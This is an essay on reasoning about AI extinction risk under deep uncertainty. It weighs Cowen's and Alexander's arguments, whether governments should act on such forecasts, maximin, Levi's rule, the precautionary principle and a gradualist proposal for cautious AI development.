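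Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He suspected that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

He also gave reasons for going ahead that don't depend on ignorance. He thought the old stability was ending anyway, so nobody could choose to keep it, and that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks. He also thought China might take the lead if the United States held back, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

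The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as reasoning that because we have no idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought a good outcome was more likely, but he denied that uncertainty was a reason to expect one.

Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, yet few people would conclude that it is nothing to worry about. He then uses the starship to test three ways of filling the gap in Cowen's argument.

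An unprecedented event, such as an alien ship reaching Earth, has no past rate from which to estimate its risk. One could argue that we should still assume a tiny risk unless there is strong evidence otherwise, because disasters that kill everyone are so rare. Humanity has also survived about a hundred major inventions. Alexander counters that about a dozen times in our ancestry, a more intelligent species wiped out the one it succeeded, so anyone who prefers one comparison has to argue for it.

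Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium, or they could be long dead. But we can't estimate the risk by counting stories. If one story in a hundred ended in our deaths, we would put the risk at 1%, and we could then halve it by inventing another hundred harmless stories.

Alexander's remaining suggestion is that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this with early statements that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when there was also no good evidence that it couldn't.

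Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't support optimism. Cowen's claim that each specific scenario is unlikely doesn't support it either, because many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk. If AI could cause a catastrophe in forty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.5% chance, the total risk would be 20%.

But Alexander overreaches when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about the starship would then have to give 50% to each of "the aliens will kill us", "they will trade with us" and "they will ignore us", which adds up to 150% for outcomes that exclude one another. This repeats the mistake of counting stories, with two stories (the statement is true or it is false) instead of a hundred. Someone who knows that little could reasonably give a range of probabilities instead of a single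 number.

The starship also frightens us partly because we know something about it. Its builders have far more powerful technology than ours, and meetings between unequal societies have often gone badly for the weaker one. The example shows that a danger can be serious even if it has no base rate. But how serious depends on what else we know, so the example can't support a probability of 33% over one of 3%.

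Alexander's objection doesn't defeat Cowen's other reasons for going ahead. If rivals will build a technology whatever we do, we should compare our building it with their building it. But these reasons are predictions about rivals, treaties and benefits, and Cowen says nobody can make reliable medium-term predictions about such a change. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* notes that even his claim that AI will overturn most people's lives is a bold forecast. He can't dismiss forecasts that favour caution while relying on his own. He also argues from the past cases of fire and printing, and that choice of reference class needs defending like any other.

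### From "unknown" to "stop"

Opponents of a technology can make the same mistake in reverse by arguing that we should stop because nobody knows what it will do. In 1796 nobody knew how vaccination would change the world, so this argument would have counted against Jenner's vaccine as much as it counts against AI.

Each of Alexander's replies works here too. A lack of proof that a technology is safe doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Listing a hundred ways it could go wrong doesn't show that it probably will, just as listing kinds of harmless aliens doesn't show that the starship is safe. And people who cite the fate of less intelligent species have to explain why that is a better comparison than past inventions.

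A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, another reply from 2023, observed that people who became radically uncertain about AI would move towards the middle, with optimists worrying more and pessimists less. Alexander, who put the risk of extinction at 33%, was already fairly near the middle, but people who put it at 99% or one in a million would have to move a long way.

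The option value of waiting is a better argument for stopping, but it requires knowing that the harm is irreversible, that people will learn something useful in the meantime, and that the world without the technology is reasonably safe. These claims may well be easier to defend than a forecast of how the technology will turn out, but not knowing how it will turn out is no reason to believe them.

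### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to researchers making the forecasts or companies using them. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, an official who wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly has to justify the loss to the people who would benefit from those models, and can't do so if the case rests on a guess.

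Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials interpret such probability estimates well. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist. They also worry that even a 1% risk to billions of people makes the expected loss so large that it could justify almost any restriction. They would prefer governments to forecast things that can be checked, such as AI's economic effects, and to choose policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

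Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, since calling a probability "negligible" is an estimate. They add that such words hide how far people disagree. When researchers asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they associated with everyday phrases about likelihood, the answers varied widely.

Putting a number on a risk can also reveal mistakes that a word like "negligible" would hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, but says they would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If they give such an attack a 1% chance, their estimate today should already be at least 1 in 100,000, because it should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later.

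Changes in a forecast can also be useful. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Policymakers who watched the forecast had a clearer warning than they got from newspapers, several of which were still predicting peace. But the forecasters had many past wars to learn from and were receiving new evidence about troops every week, so we can infer little from this success about forecasts of extinction.

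A government that allows a technology without stating a probability of catastrophe is still acting as if that probability were low enough to accept. One reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The same reader suggested that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk turns out to be high.

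Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle rather than a finding about evidence, and others could put the burden on developers, who may be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation is reasonable whoever has the burden. A survey median isn't enough reason to ban or allow something. A government could instead publish the range of estimates it considered, the arguments behind them, and whether its policy would still make sense at each end of the range.

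### Choosing with a range

Suppose a society thinks a technology has between a 30% and 80% chance of being good. It can adopt the technology everywhere, adopt it with strict limits, or refuse it. The limits prevent most of the harm but also eliminate more than half of the benefit.

| Option | Value if good | Value if bad | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | +10 | −10 | −4 | +6 |
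| Adopt with limits | +4 | −1 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of adopting the technology everywhere is negative at one end of the range and positive at the other, so the society can't use expected value to decide and needs another rule.

Under *maximin*, it should choose the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcomes are −10, −1 and 0, so it should refuse. Maximin ignores probability, so the answer would be the same even if the technology had a 99.9% chance of being good. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone following this rule would turn down a much better job in another city if they had to fly there, because the plane might crash.

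If the society instead picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, as in the reply to Elga, it should adopt the technology with limits. The lowest expected value of that option is +0.5, compared with −4 and 0 for the other two. This rule is still cautious, but it uses what the society knows about the probabilities.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option with the highest expected value at some probability in the range. Adopting the technology everywhere is best if the chance of a good outcome is above 60%, and adopting it with limits is best between 20% and 60%. Refusing is best only below 20%, which is outside the range. Levi's basic rule therefore allows full or limited adoption and rules out refusal, the option that maximin selects.

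These results depend on the figures. If limited adoption would lose 2 units instead of 1 when the technology is bad, its lowest expected value falls to −0.2, and the highest-minimum rule favors refusal instead. Levi's rule would then allow all three options. Philosophers who defend ranges say this is appropriate, because the evidence doesn't settle the choice. A government still has to choose, and its choice will reflect its caution as well as its beliefs.

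However, people can be very unsure whether a technology will turn out well and still have a clear answer about whether to adopt it, provided they have good reasons for their estimates of how good or bad the outcomes would be. If the bad outcome of adopting the technology everywhere were worth −200, the expected value would be negative throughout the range, from −137 at a 30% chance of success to −32 at 80%. If the good outcome were worth +100 and the bad one −10, it would be positive throughout, from +23 to +78.

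### Precaution

Many governments respond to uncertain dangers with the *precautionary principle*. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against possible serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might be harmful, or require those who want to do something new to prove it is safe.

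The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one forbids every option, including doing nothing, because any of them might cause harm. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they are sure it is safe, they protect some patients from side effects but let others die without treatment. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Banning genetically modified crops avoids whatever dangers they have but could leave some people hungrier. Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, such as familiar ones.

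This is a serious problem for anyone who uses precaution to defend the status quo, and status quo bias makes the mistake easy to miss. But it doesn't rule out every form of precaution. Sunstein himself thinks maximin can be reasonable for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if avoiding them doesn't require giving up too much or create equally bad dangers.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, makes sense if three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule guarantees, and the other options could lead to results they can't accept. Gardiner also limits the rule to realistic dangers, so that far-fetched fears can't rule out harmless acts such as dropping a pencil.

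Advanced AI fits some of these conditions better than others. There are no reliable probabilities, and most people would find extinction unacceptable. But people with incurable diseases may care a great deal about AI's potential benefits, and refusing AI would not guarantee humanity's survival if a pandemic or a nuclear war could still wipe it out. Gardiner's rule is better suited to technologies with modest benefits. Someone deciding whether to put a slightly cheaper refrigerant in every home, knowing that it might destroy the ozone layer, would have good reason to follow the rule.

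### Small steps

A cautious society can also look for options between full adoption and refusal. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes how a superintelligent AI should behave if it is unsure of its own judgement. It should avoid disruption, take a "baby step" towards what it thinks is best, then pause to see what happens and how others react before reassessing. Schwitzgebel cites Edmund Burke, who argued after the French Revolution that sudden changes have unforeseeable consequences, while existing institutions have at least lasted.

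The advice seems just as suitable for the people who build such systems. It works best when they can undo each step, a condition that Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss. A city can let driverless taxis into one district and withdraw them if there are accidents. But small steps can mislead if the danger appears only at scale, as it did with CFCs, which seemed harmless in the first few thousand refrigerators.

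Schwitzgebel's hypothetical AI should also seek the support of others before acting. If one person can bring about a change alone, it may happen even though 99% of people think it would be a mistake. This risk grows with the number of people who could act alone. Suppose a hundred developers could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if every developer is well informed, the technology will probably be released unless they have agreed that nobody will release it without the others' consent.
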